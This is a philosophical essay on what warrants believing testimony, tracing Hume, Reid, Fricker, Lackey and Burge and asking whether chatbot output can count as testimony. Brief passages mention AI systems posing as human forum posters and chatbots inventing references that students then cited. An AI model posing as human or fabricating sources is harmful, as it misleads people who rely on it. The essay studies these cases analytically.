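# What Warrants Trusting Testimony When Speakers May Be AI Systems

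## Testimony and the dispute over what justifies believing it

In philosophy, testimony is any statement that a speaker offers to others as true, in speech or in writing, and not only what witnesses say in court. A stranger giving directions, a chemist writing a textbook and a neighbour mentioning that the bakery has closed are all testifying. The epistemology of testimony, a branch of the theory of knowledge, asks what makes it rational to believe such statements when the hearer has not checked them and often could not. David Hume and Thomas Reid gave opposed answers in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still divide along roughly the same lines. Both assumed that speakers are human. AI systems now produce statements that read like those of people, sometimes labelled as AI output and sometimes under a human name, so the question arises for machines as well.

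Suppose a resident opens the town's online forum and finds ten posts, under ten different names, saying that the tap water is unsafe. The resident can't test the water, has never met the posters, and must decide whether to keep drinking it.

Philosophers disagree about which statements count as testimony. C. A. J. Coady's standard work *Testimony* (1992) sets three conditions, as reported in Nick Leonard's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. First, the statement must be evidence for the claim, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. Second, the speaker must have the competence or authority to make it. Third, it must bear on an open question for people who need evidence. Critics reply that a person known to be wildly unreliable who announces that humans burst into flames all the time has still testified, although the announcement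 is not evidence for the claim. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which someone reasonably intends to convey information by an act of communication, from hearer testimony, in which the audience reasonably takes the act as conveying information, whatever the speaker meant by it. The choice of definition affects whether a machine can testify, but the resident's practical problem is the same under any of them.

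### How much rests on the word of others

The tap water is an ordinary case of relying on testimony. Jonathan Adler, in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry under the same title, quotes Coady's list of things most people accept without having observed them: how blood circulates, what the laws of the land are, that the lights in the sky are immensely distant bodies. People also know their own date of birth because somebody told them.

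John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that even scientists, whose job is to check claims, depend on others as heavily as anyone. His main example is a 1983 particle-physics article with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups, which went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved the short-lived charmed particles they were looking for. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not even know how their colleagues had reached a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result called for it, and most theorists could not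 have run the experiment.

Hardwig thought the case differed from ordinary science only in degree. Scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong. He observed that most footnotes are appeals to authority. When a researcher is exposed as a fraud, colleagues are horrified partly because they realise how much of their own work rests on results they never verified.

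From this Hardwig drew a general account of how a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, typically because B has grounds for thinking that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. On Hardwig's account, B's reasons concern A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. B may also rely on C's opinion of A, and such chains can be long, but a sound chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig considered it a romantic ideal for each person to think everything through alone. Anyone who pursued this ideal across the board would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, and if we made it the standard of rationality, we would have to say that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members are.

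He allowed that a layperson may refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument regardless of who made it. When the best experts disagree, he thought the layperson should suspend belief or admit to having decided on a non-rational basis.

Hardwig holds that, in the case of expertise, B needs good reasons to think that A has done the work. The resident has no such reasons about a stranger on a forum, and neither does a tourist about a passer-by who gives directions to the station. Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether the resident and the tourist may still believe what they are told.

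### The two camps

Warrant is whatever makes a belief rational to hold, even if the believer cannot say what that is. Many philosophers call much the same thing "justification." A defeater is a fact or consideration that removes the warrant a belief would otherwise have. Defeaters differ in strength. The resident has evidence against trusting the post after learning that the poster has made up contamination stories before. If the resident learns only that the poster sells water filters, the post may still be honest, but the resident can no longer presume that it is.

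Default trust means believing what one is told unless something counts against it. Adler compares it to the way a computer saves a document to the current drive unless the user chooses another. Just as the user needs no specific reason to use that drive, the hearer needs no specific reason to believe the speaker and has no duty to look for objections.

Anti-reductionists think default trust is rational. They hold that a hearer has warrant for believing a speaker so long as no undefeated defeater shows that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. Reductionists hold that the hearer must also have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. They are called reductionists because they think warrant from testimony reduces to warrant from perception, memory and inference. For example, I heard her say it, I remember that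 people like her have usually been right, and I conclude that she is probably right now. Anti-reductionists regard testimony as a source of warrant in its own right, as perception and memory are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady used both labels in 1973, and the practical difference is that reductionists demand more of the hearer.

Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides agree that people learn a great deal from one another, but argue about how and when they do.

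### Hume and Reid

The reductionist position goes back to David Hume's *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. Hume granted that no kind of reasoning is more common or more necessary to human life than reasoning from what others report. But he saw no connection, prior to experience, between a person's saying something and its being so. He held that our confidence in testimony comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", just as we expect June to be warmer than December because it has been in the past. Experience has taught us that people have tolerable memories, are generally inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie. Hume wrote that if we had not learned this, we would place no confidence in human testimony at all.

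Since the trust comes from experience, its strength should vary with experience. Hume thought it should weaken when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. An unlikely story also weakens it, because the hearer's experience of witnesses then conflicts with their experience of the world. In an example close to the resident's forum, Hume remarked that rumours of marriages spread faster than any other kind of report in country places and provincial towns, because people enjoy being first with the news. A sensible person, he said, pays no attention to them until better evidence arrives.

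Thomas Reid argued in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the work behind *The Philosophy of Reid*, that nature, by which he meant God, has given human beings two matching principles. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth. He thought even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people tell the truth unprompted but need a motive to lie. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others tell us.

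Reid defended the second principle mainly by pointing to children. If people believed others because experience had taught them to, small children would believe nothing and the most experienced adults would believe the most. He argued that credulity is instead unlimited in childhood and shrinks as children meet with deceit. Reid added that if the mind stayed evenly balanced between belief and disbelief until it had reasons, most people would lose the greatest benefits of society, because they could not find reasons for even a thousandth of what they hear. He compared the mind to a pair of scales that tips towards belief when there is nothing in the opposite pan.

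Reid did not recommend that adults stay as trusting as infants. He thought that as people's reason matures, they learn to suspect some testimony and reject some. They also find reasons to rely on other testimony much more firmly than instinct alone would support, such as the character, number and disinterestedness of the witnesses and the impossibility of their having colluded. Later anti-reductionists such as Coady and Tyler Burge have argued for default trust on other grounds, chiefly the nature of language and of reason.

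In practice, Hume and Reid would agree about most cases. They would disagree about a single forum post by an unknown author that gives readers no particular reason to trust or doubt it. A follower of Hume would need some evidence of how reliable similar posts have been before believing it, while a follower of Reid would believe it until there was a reason not to.

### Trusting speakers in general or trusting this one

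Reductionists disagree about what the hearer needs reasons for. Global reductionists say the hearer needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, and can then apply that generalisation to each new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the standard objections. First, to confirm that Alice told the truth I may have to rely on Bill, and to confirm Bill on Carly, so the checking either returns to Alice or never ends. Second, nobody has time to verify a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. Third, testimony may be too varied to have a single level of reliability, since people are very good at reporting which music they like and much worse at reporting on politics.

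Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, conceded that the global project of vindicating testimony as a whole is hopeless, but denied that anyone needs it. She was answering an argument for default trust, which holds that people often gain knowledge through testimony but generally cannot confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to presume it. Fricker agreed that people often gain knowledge this way, but argued that a hearer can very often find out enough about a particular speaker, on a given occasion and subject, to confirm that the speaker is trustworthy. Philosophers call her position local reductionism.

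Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy with respect to a particular utterance if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent about its content. Competence here means that if the speaker were sincerely to assert that content on that occasion, it would be true. The "were" and "would" are needed because a simple "if she says it, it is true" would hold of anybody whenever the claim happened to be true, so we could learn nothing about the speaker from it. Fricker wanted a property of the speaker that a hearer could have evidence for without first knowing whether the claim is true.

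The evidence comes from treating the speaker as a person whose behaviour needs explaining, and considering why she would say this, here, to this hearer. Fricker required the hearer to stay continuously alert to signs of dishonesty or incompetence, but not to investigate the speaker's background. Much of this alertness is unconscious, and it draws on tone of voice and manner as well as background knowledge. While staying alert, the hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere unless there are signs to the contrary. The hearer may also assume that a speaker is competent, but only on subjects about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast, or what familiar objects are in front of them. On anything harder, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and situation.

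Fricker denied that these assumptions amount to default trust. Anti-reductionists excuse the hearer from assessing the speaker, whereas Fricker requires the hearer to keep assessing, with the assumptions only as a starting point. On her account, a resident who stays alert may accept a forum post that reads "my water came out brown this morning", because it reports an everyday observation. But "the water is unsafe" is a claim about chemistry and health, so the resident needs to know something about how the poster could tell.

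Anti-reductionists object that this still asks too much. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without any grounds for judging them reliable. Travellers seem to gain knowledge from strangers in countries where they know little about how honest people tend to be. Some critics also cite psychological evidence that people are poor at spotting false testimony, in which case the alertness Fricker asks for may achieve little. Fricker later exempted young children from the requirement.

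Reductionists make the opposite objection, that anti-reductionism permits gullibility. In a later paper, Fricker gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The reader has no reason either to doubt the blog or to believe it, yet default trust appears to permit belief. Some anti-reductionists have responded by requiring hearers to watch for defeaters. Fricker had already argued that a hearer who must always watch for signs of untrustworthiness is in effect assessing the speaker, so the supposed right to presume trustworthiness disappears.

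### Vouching, and the speaker's share

The positions described so far focus on the hearer's own grounds for belief. Defenders of the assurance view, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, think this overlooks what is special about being told something. On their view, a person who tells you that the ice cream shop is open invites you to trust her and vouches for the claim, and her assurance is at least part of what gives you warrant. They add that an assurance is not a piece of evidence. It has to be given intentionally, whereas a fingerprint shows that someone was in the shop even if they left it by accident.

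Lackey replies to the assurance view with the case of an eavesdropper. Two people hear the same remark, know the same things about the speaker and are equally good judges of what they hear, but the speaker is addressing only one of them. It is hard to see why that person's belief should be better founded than the eavesdropper's. On a public forum, the two roles are hard to distinguish because a post is addressed to anyone who reads it. The assurance view does require someone who vouches for what is said, and Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, are among those who doubt that a generative AI system can do this.

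Lackey's own proposal places requirements on both the hearer and the speaker. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006), she described the literature as offering only two general options, reductionism and its denial, and rejected both. As Palermos summarises her view in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*, the warrant we get from testimony is neither reducible to perception, memory and induction nor completely independent of them. The hearer must have some reasons that do not come from testimony, but these can be much weaker than reductionists demand, since they need only make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The speaker must be a reliable source of true statements.

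Two of Lackey's cases show why her view requires something of both the hearer and the speaker. In one, you see aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, in which they seem to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt the notebook, but you also do not know whether these beings tell the truth, whether they write fiction, or whether their words mean what ours do. Lackey concludes that believing it would be irrational, so a hearer needs some positive reason to trust a report. In the other case, a creationist teacher tells her pupils, correctly and from good textbooks, that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not know this, because she does not believe it, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her. The speaker therefore has to be reliable in what she says, which she can be without believing it.

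If warrant depends on the speaker's actual reliability, two posts that look identical to the resident may still differ in the warrant they give, because one comes from a careful neighbour and the other from a careless one. Critics of this view find that hard to accept, since the resident has no reason to prefer either post. Reductionists avoid the result by making warrant depend only on the hearer's reasons for believing what was said.

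### Three questions about ten posts

Nearly all of this literature is deliberately limited to one speaker at a time. Adler sets aside cases in which several speakers agree, to isolate what a hearer gains from a single person's word. The resident has ten posts, any of which may have come from a machine. This raises three questions that people often treat as one.

One question is whether the resident may believe a speaker known to be an AI system. Suppose one of the posts is labeled as written by a chatbot, or the resident leaves the forum and asks a chatbot directly. The resident knows what kind of thing produced the statement, and the difficulty is whether the reasons for believing people extend to such an identified AI speaker. A reader who follows Hume would look for a record of accuracy. A reader who follows Reid would have to ask whether the principle of veracity, which Reid thought nature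 had planted in human beings, has any counterpart in a manufactured system.

Another question is whether the resident may believe a speaker who might be an AI system. Most posts carry no label, so the name above the text may belong to a neighbour or to a disguised AI speaker, a system that somebody has presented as a human being. The resident has to decide whether this doubt is itself a defeater. The answer may differ from the one for labelled machines. A person could reasonably rely on a chatbot for facts about water treatment and still distrust a chatbot that claims to be a mother of two on the next street, because whoever set it up has already lied about what it is.

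The remaining question is how much evidence the agreement of ten such speakers provides, even if all of them are human. Ten people who each tested their own tap give the resident much stronger evidence than ten people who all read the same leaflet, because only the first group's reports are independent. Reports are independent when, given whether the water is safe, one report does not help predict the others. If the posters may be AI systems, all ten posts may come from one model or one operator. The resident could then have no reason to doubt any single post and still be wrong to count them as ten independent reports.

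## Whether an AI system can testify

Suppose the resident leaves the forum and asks a chatbot whether the town's tap water is safe to drink. The chatbot correctly answers that it is. If a chemist had said the same, philosophers would call it testimony and disagree about what entitles the resident to believe it. Most have held that a machine's answer is not testimony. If they are right, the arguments for believing what people tell us, including the arguments for default trust, may not apply to the chatbot's answer.

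### The standard denial

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this denial. Together they make the following argument:

1. Anyone who testifies intends to convey something, is answerable for its truth, and is someone others can trust, as opposed to something they merely rely on.
2. AI systems have no intentions, cannot answer for their output, and are not fit objects of trust.
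3. So the output of AI systems is not testimony.

The argument succeeds if at least one of these requirements is genuine and AI systems fail it, so a critic has to address all of them.

The reason for requiring an intention is that testifying seems to be something a speaker does. Diaries challenge this requirement. Sylvia Plath did not write hers for the public, yet people who read them after her death learned about her life. Lackey's definition of testimony covers such cases because it has separate halves for speaker and hearer. It also seems to cover the chatbot's answer, since the resident reasonably takes it as conveying information. Lackey nevertheless reserves testimony for persons, among whom she counts nonhuman animals, because persons have all sorts of intentions, desires and goals. The diaries do not refute her on this point, because Plath meant something by what she wrote even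 though she did not intend to inform her later readers.

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine that prints out its internal state can break down but cannot lie, and that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Philip Nickel replied that a machine can speak insincerely if its designer makes it do so. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) mentions call centres whose automatic message tells callers they are third in line, when the designers chose that number only because they expect it to keep callers on the phone. In that case the designers are deceiving the callers, but no designer chose the chatbot's sentence about the water, so it is harder to find even that much intention behind it. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) presumes that current systems have no mental states of their own, but acknowledges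 that some philosophers are willing to say they do.

Sanford Goldberg defends the answerability requirement. He observes that if a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, never the computer. He compares relying on a machine to relying on a thermometer, where your belief is only as good as your own grounds for it, such as the thermometer's record or its maker's reputation. Billy Wheeler replies with the example of a burglar who steals a diamond and a trader who buys it without asking questions. Both do wrong, but they break different rules, and we can judge the trader without deciding what to think of the burglar. Wheeler concludes that we can likewise judge whether a hearer believes responsibly even if nobody can assess the speaker.

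Freiman and Miller add that the people who make and maintain a machine are answerable for it. Goldberg could object that a thermometer's makers vouch for its general reliability, not for a particular reading of 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller reply with the example of a constable on patrol who asks how his wife is. A paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour relay his question to her and bring back the answer, "She's fine." These messengers answer only for passing the words on correctly, yet the constable receives testimony. The example proves less than Freiman and Miller need, however, because the wife herself answers for the claim. When a chatbot composes a new sentence, such as one saying that a town's water is safe, there may be no one who ever asserted it.

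The requirement of trust rests on Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. On this view, a driver who trusts a bridge is trusting the people who built and maintain it. But hearers can learn from a speaker without this kind of trust. On Hume's account, a hearer believes witnesses because similar witnesses have usually been right, which requires no relationship that they could betray. The resident loses something by consulting a machine only if part of the warrant comes from a speaker's personal assurance, as the assurance view holds.

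### Quasi-testimony and AI-testimony

Some philosophers reserve the word "testimony" for people and use another term for machine output. Freiman and Miller call it quasi-testimony when it meets two conditions. The designers must have built the machine to produce linguistic output that a hearer experiences in much the same way as human testimony. The output must also conform to an epistemic norm that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in the same setting. Their standard example is an airport loudspeaker. They ask why, if an employee's gate announcement is an assertion, the same announcement from a computer is not, since it has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way.

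Freiman and Miller listed four differences to justify the "quasi" in "quasi-testimony". Machines are not playful, they keep to scripts and narrow contexts, they lack moral worth, and they make errors that no human would make. For example, one payment system charged a driver US$81 billion for a tank of petrol. Freiman and Miller based the list on the technology of their time and said that progress might force them to rethink it. Current chatbots make jokes and move between subjects without a script, so the first two differences no longer hold. Of the other two, only the strange errors affect whether the resident should believe the answer about the water.

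Freiman later proposed a narrower concept, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or allow the hearer to infer one. An AI system must have generated the output, and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other human directly involved. Receiving it must feel to the hearer like receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree. A defibrillator that gives recorded instructions fails the second condition, as does a phone that reads out your brother's text message. The chatbot's answer about the water meets all three. Freiman agrees that the system has no intentions and is not answerable, and he assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind it, but leaves open how they should divide it.

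Under his formal definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. Taken literally, this is too broad, because a correct guess by the chatbot would meet every condition, yet the resident would not know that the water is safe. The definition identifies a kind of output but doesn't explain what warrants believing it. Quasi-testimony comes closer to explaining this because it includes a norm. A justified expectation that the system meets the standard we would apply to a human adviser could then warrant the resident's belief, but the resident would still need some reason to think that the system meets it.

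### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a harsher conclusion from the fact that machines cannot answer for what they output. They follow Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means committing yourself to it, to whatever follows from it, and to defending it with reasons. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but shows no sign of fleeing has not grasped what the words mean. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines cannot assert anything, because speakers are responsible for what they assert and nobody can hold a machine responsible. They call a machine's output "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it.

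The word "worthless" overstates Sparrow and Flenady's own position. They liken AI output to a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not made a claim, so the listener cannot hold it to the commitments a speaker would take on by saying the same thing. Sparrow and Flenady also allow that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that it tracks the facts, and form beliefs on that basis, but that person is then responsible for those beliefs.

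On this account, if the water company runs the chatbot and stands behind its answers, the resident's warrant comes from the company's word. If nobody has vouched for the chatbot on this subject, the resident has to rely on its record and take responsibility for the conclusion, and can't justify it by saying "the machine said so". Sparrow and Flenady think that a community decides who is qualified to vouch for a machine, based on factors such as professional standing and a history of sound judgement, and that it can always withdraw its approval. They therefore think people can work around the testimony gap but never close it. They also worry that we may unfairly blame people for claims they had no means of checking.

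The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) makes a related argument from how people converse. Someone who asserts something in public risks some reputation and remains available for questions, whereas text from a language model has no such person behind it. The same text can therefore deserve different reactions depending on whether a person or a model produced it. The point about reputation is stronger than the one about questions, because the resident can ask the chatbot where its information comes from, which a reader can't do with a book. A model can build up a record of accuracy, but unlike a Person with a reputation, it loses nothing if it spoils that record.

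### Passing on knowledge without asserting

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that chatbots assert anything but still holds that people learn from them. Almotahari treats conversation as a joint undertaking in which a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Almotahari argues that present language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they cannot be cooperative speakers. On this account, to assert something is to exercise an ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do. That ability requires being able to cooperate, so present models cannot assert.

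The argument depends mostly on the claim that models lack discursive respect. Almotahari supports this claim indirectly, by arguing that respect in a joint undertaking calls for respect in return. If a chatbot had shown us anything like discursive respect, we would owe it some too. But you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering, whereas you owe a person an explanation or an apology if you walk away in the middle of their sentence. A critic could reply that a system might reliably work out what the resident wants to know, and answer accurately, without being the kind of thing that anyone can wrong. Almotahari answers that such a disposition would not play the role that respect plays between people. That may be so, but the resident needs only an accurate answer about the water.

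The argument also poses a dilemma for quasi-testimony. If quasi-testimony depends on cooperation, models cannot produce it, and if it does not, it passes on knowledge in a different way from human testimony. Almotahari accepts that knowledge can be passed on in other ways, and suggests that language models may resemble reliable clocks or animal signals. Very young children do not make assertions in this technical sense either, though they too can pass on knowledge. On this view, the resident can learn from the chatbot that the water is safe, and the warrant is independent evidence that the chatbot's output is reliable.

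### Instruments and testifiers

If the chatbot resembles a clock, perhaps its answer is an instrument reading. On Ernest Sosa's account, we learn from both people and instruments because their outputs reliably indicate the truth, and we may rely on an instrument once experience or other people's word supports the assumption that it is reliable. The resident's warrant for believing the chatbot would then have the same structure as a driver's warrant for believing a fuel gauge.

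Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that the instrument view assesses the device and the user's senses but neglects the content of the device's sentences. A fuel gauge measures one thing, and the fuel level physically causes the needle to move. A chatbot uses software and vast amounts of data to produce sentences on any subject, and being accurate about chemistry does not make it accurate about a particular town. He proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs acquired from sentences a machine produces. The objection has merit, but a defender of the instrument view can meet it by asking for separate evidence of the chatbot's accuracy on each subject.

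People also treat chatbots differently from gauges. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) borrows Edward Craig's distinction between a mere source of information, such as a thermometer, and an informant, whom we question and hold to standards. Users tell chatbots that they are wrong, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. Petruzella's evidence is mostly introspection and the way companies design chatbots, and a habit that the design encourages isn't necessarily sound. Still, the resident can ask a chatbot which test results its answer relies on and then look them up, which isn't possible with a gauge.

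*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) suggests that whether a source is an instrument or a testifier depends on how the hearer uses its answer. A hearer who is told that the water is safe and believes exactly that treats the source as a testifier, while one who uses the answer to work out something else treats it as an instrument. If you keep your clock ten minutes fast and it shows 1:55, you believe that it is 1:45. The clock is never right, but it is stable, meaning that its output depends on the time in a constant way, and you know how to correct for the error. People sometimes treat human speakers this way too. In a well-known anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares and concluded that it was time to sell. Similarly, if the resident has found that the chatbot's information about the town always runs a year behind, the resident could justifiably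 conclude from its answer that the water was safe last year, but not that it is safe today.

Iizuka also offers a simple model of hearers who take output at face value but do not accept all of it. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's statement is true, and *b* the probability that the hearer judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement is true, given that the hearer believes it, is

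*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the hearer judges correctly 90% of the time, this gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. A discerning hearer can therefore get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source, but the improvement comes entirely from the hearer. If the resident knows nothing about water and judges no better than a coin toss, *b* is 0.5 and the result falls back to 60%. Iizuka warns that skills people developed for spotting human falsehoods may not work on machines.

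### Modelling the chatbot as a testifier

Bell doubts that new categories help much. Once we have defined AI-testimony, we still have to work out when to believe it, and a definition may leave out cases that matter. In Bell's example, a student generates several essays with language models, picks one and submits it. The professor detects the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. Because a person selected the text, it may fall outside Freiman's definition, as may a forum post that a neighbour chose from several chatbot drafts.

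Bell proposes that, to answer a question about an AI system, we treat it as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. The justification comes from Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. We may carry a conclusion over from a model to its target if the two share observable features, those features make the conclusion true in the model, and we know of no difference that would prevent them from doing so in the target. One of Bell's examples is choosing between competing AI systems. With human experts, a layperson would look at their track records, their biases and interests, and whether other experts agree with them. These factors bear on who is likely to be right, and Bell thinks they matter for the same reason when the experts are machines.

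To decide whether to believe the chatbot about the water, the resident would ask what would justify believing a human adviser. A good record on such questions and access to recent test results would help, and both have counterparts in a chatbot. Other reasons do not carry over. Hume thought we believe people partly because they feel shame when caught in a lie, but Bell's list of differences includes that an AI system has no sincerity and does not suffer the consequences of being wrong. The resident's confidence in the chatbot therefore cannot depend on conscience or fear of exposure. Bell's proposal is useful as a method because it requires the resident to identify which features of a good adviser justify belief.

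### Speakers who do not believe what they say

Lackey's cases support the idea that a hearer can gain knowledge from a reliable statement even when the speaker does not believe it. In one case, a creationist teacher correctly teaches evolution. In another, retold by the blog *sotto voce*, a woman named Bertha mistakes deer for horses but reports them as deer. Her neighbour Henry has good evidence that her reports are reliable, and Lackey concludes that when Bertha tells him she saw a deer on the trail, he knows there was one.

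If listeners can gain knowledge from Bertha, a chatbot's lack of beliefs does not prevent people from learning from it. As Freiman and Miller report, Wheeler goes further and asks why instruments should not testify, if testifying does not require belief. The cases alone do not support that step, because the teacher and Bertha, though they lack the right beliefs, both mean to tell their listeners something and can answer for it. Lackey's view still explains the resident's warrant, even if we follow her in refusing to call the chatbot a testifier. On her view, the chatbot's statements about water must be reliable, and the resident must have some positive reason to rely on them.

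### What the label changes

If two residents have the same evidence that the chatbot is usually right about drinking water, it is hard to see why they should differ in confidence just because one calls its answer testimony and the other calls it a reading. Fricker describes automated announcements at railway stations as "fake testimony", but even she accepts that travellers who discover a machine is speaking keep their basis for believing what they hear. She says what matters is that the announcement relays what somebody knows. For a reductionist, the label changes almost nothing, since the resident needs evidence of reliability in either case.

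If someone is accountable for an AI system's output, that can still be evidence that the output is accurate. A water company that faces complaints and lawsuits over wrong answers has a motive to check what its chatbot tells customers. A resident who knows this has a better reason to believe the company's chatbot than a chatbot nobody is accountable for. The reason is equally good whether the answer counts as the company's testimony or as a reading from the company's instrument.

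Whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony matters most to people who accept default trust. If hearers may presume that testimony, and only testimony, is true, then the classification determines whether the resident can begin by believing the chatbot or has to find evidence first. But a definition cannot settle that by itself, because broadening it would not make chatbots more accurate. The resident may presume that the chatbot is right only if the grounds for presuming that people speak truly also hold for machines, and defenders of default trust disagree about what those grounds are.

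## Arguments for trusting speakers by default

Defenders of default trust disagree about what makes it rational. Tyler Burge appeals to the nature of reason, C. A. J. Coady to the conditions for having a language at all, and Peter Graham to the function of the human capacity to understand speech. Others point out that speakers have a reputation to lose. All of these reasons plausibly support trusting a neighbour who posts about the town's water. We have to examine their premises to see whether they also support trusting a machine.

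### What people do and what they are entitled to do

People trust by default, whether or not they should. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls his account of this habit truth-default theory. In *When to believe lies*, he explains that people are usually honest unless they have a specific reason to deceive, and usually believe one another unless something triggers suspicion. The theory grew out of experiments in which participants tried to tell honest messages from lies. Across hundreds of studies, they were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed more often than they doubted, even when researchers warned them about possible deceit, so they judged honest messages more accurately than lies.

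Levine thinks the habit of trusting speakers by default serves people well, because assessing all the information they receive would be an unbearable burden. But a useful habit can still produce unwarranted beliefs. Someone who believes every claim will be right exactly as often as the speakers are. If 95 of every 100 posts on a town forum are true, a resident who believes them all is right 95% of the time. If an operator then adds invented posts until half of all posts are false, the resident is right only half the time and may not notice the change.

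The fact that people continue to trust what they hear is some evidence that they are right to. People act on what they hear, as Adler's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, so if most of it were false, their actions would mostly fail and they would become less trusting. This argument is weaker for machines, because people developed the habit of trust with human speakers. It also assumes that people discover their mistakes. A resident who buys bottled water for a year because of ten false posts may never find out that the tap water was fine.

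In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI, starting with students who used references that an AI system had made up. Levine argues that people do not consider whether what they read is true unless something triggers them to, which leaves them open to misinformation. This is a problem for anti-reductionists, who count on hearers to stop trusting when they meet a defeater. An invented reference looks like a real one, so nothing prompts the student to doubt it until somebody tries to find the article.

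### From intelligible speech to a rational source

In *Content Preservation* (1993), Burge defended the Acceptance Principle: a person is entitled to accept something that is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. His argument does not depend on how often people tell the truth. Begby explains, in a review of Burge's collected papers on the subject, *Cognition through Understanding*, that an entitlement is a kind of warrant people can have without being able to give reasons for their belief. Small children, for example, are entitled to believe what they see, although they could not defend those beliefs.

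Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If an utterance is intelligible and presents something as true, this is a sign that it comes from a rational source.
2. If a source is rational, this is a sign that what it presents as true is true.
3. So an intelligible utterance that presents something as true is a sign of truth.
4. So a hearer is entitled to accept it, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

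Burge thought that nothing could express a proposition unless beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons lay behind it somewhere. He also thought that a rational being must have abilities, such as perception and memory, that mostly produce true beliefs in normal conditions, and must be able to correct its errors. Graham stresses that the argument covers any rational source, even a Martian or "an intelligent blob", so unlike Reid's principle of veracity, it would cover machines if they are rational.

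Burge's argument first runs into trouble when it infers a rational source from intelligibility. In 1993 almost all fluent writing on unfamiliar subjects came from people. Language models now produce such writing too, and *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that they have any internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. That denial is hard to reconcile with a chatbot changing its answer when a user shows it a new test result, then keeping the new answer for the rest of the conversation. But a defender of Burge needs more than behavior that resembles belief revision. The resident can easily understand a post without knowing whether it came from something that uses reasons.

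Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, challenge an even earlier step, the assumption that the resident understands the post. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the resident only seems to understand a model's post, but this would not by itself remove the resident's entitlement. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, attributes two principles to Burge. One entitles us to treat what seems to be understanding as real understanding, and the other entitles us to accept what we take someone to have asserted. Both allow for honest mistakes. The resident would lose the entitlement only if they gained a reason to think that the post was meaningless, for example by learning that a model wrote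 it and finding Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument convincing.

A defender of Burge could also say that a model's rationality comes second-hand from the people who wrote its training text, since some of their reasoning may survive in its output. Burge's own summary, which Adler quotes, allows for this because it describes intelligible statements as backed by "a rational source or resource of reason". Memory is such a resource, although it is not a rational being, and Burge later argued that some computers are also resources of reason.

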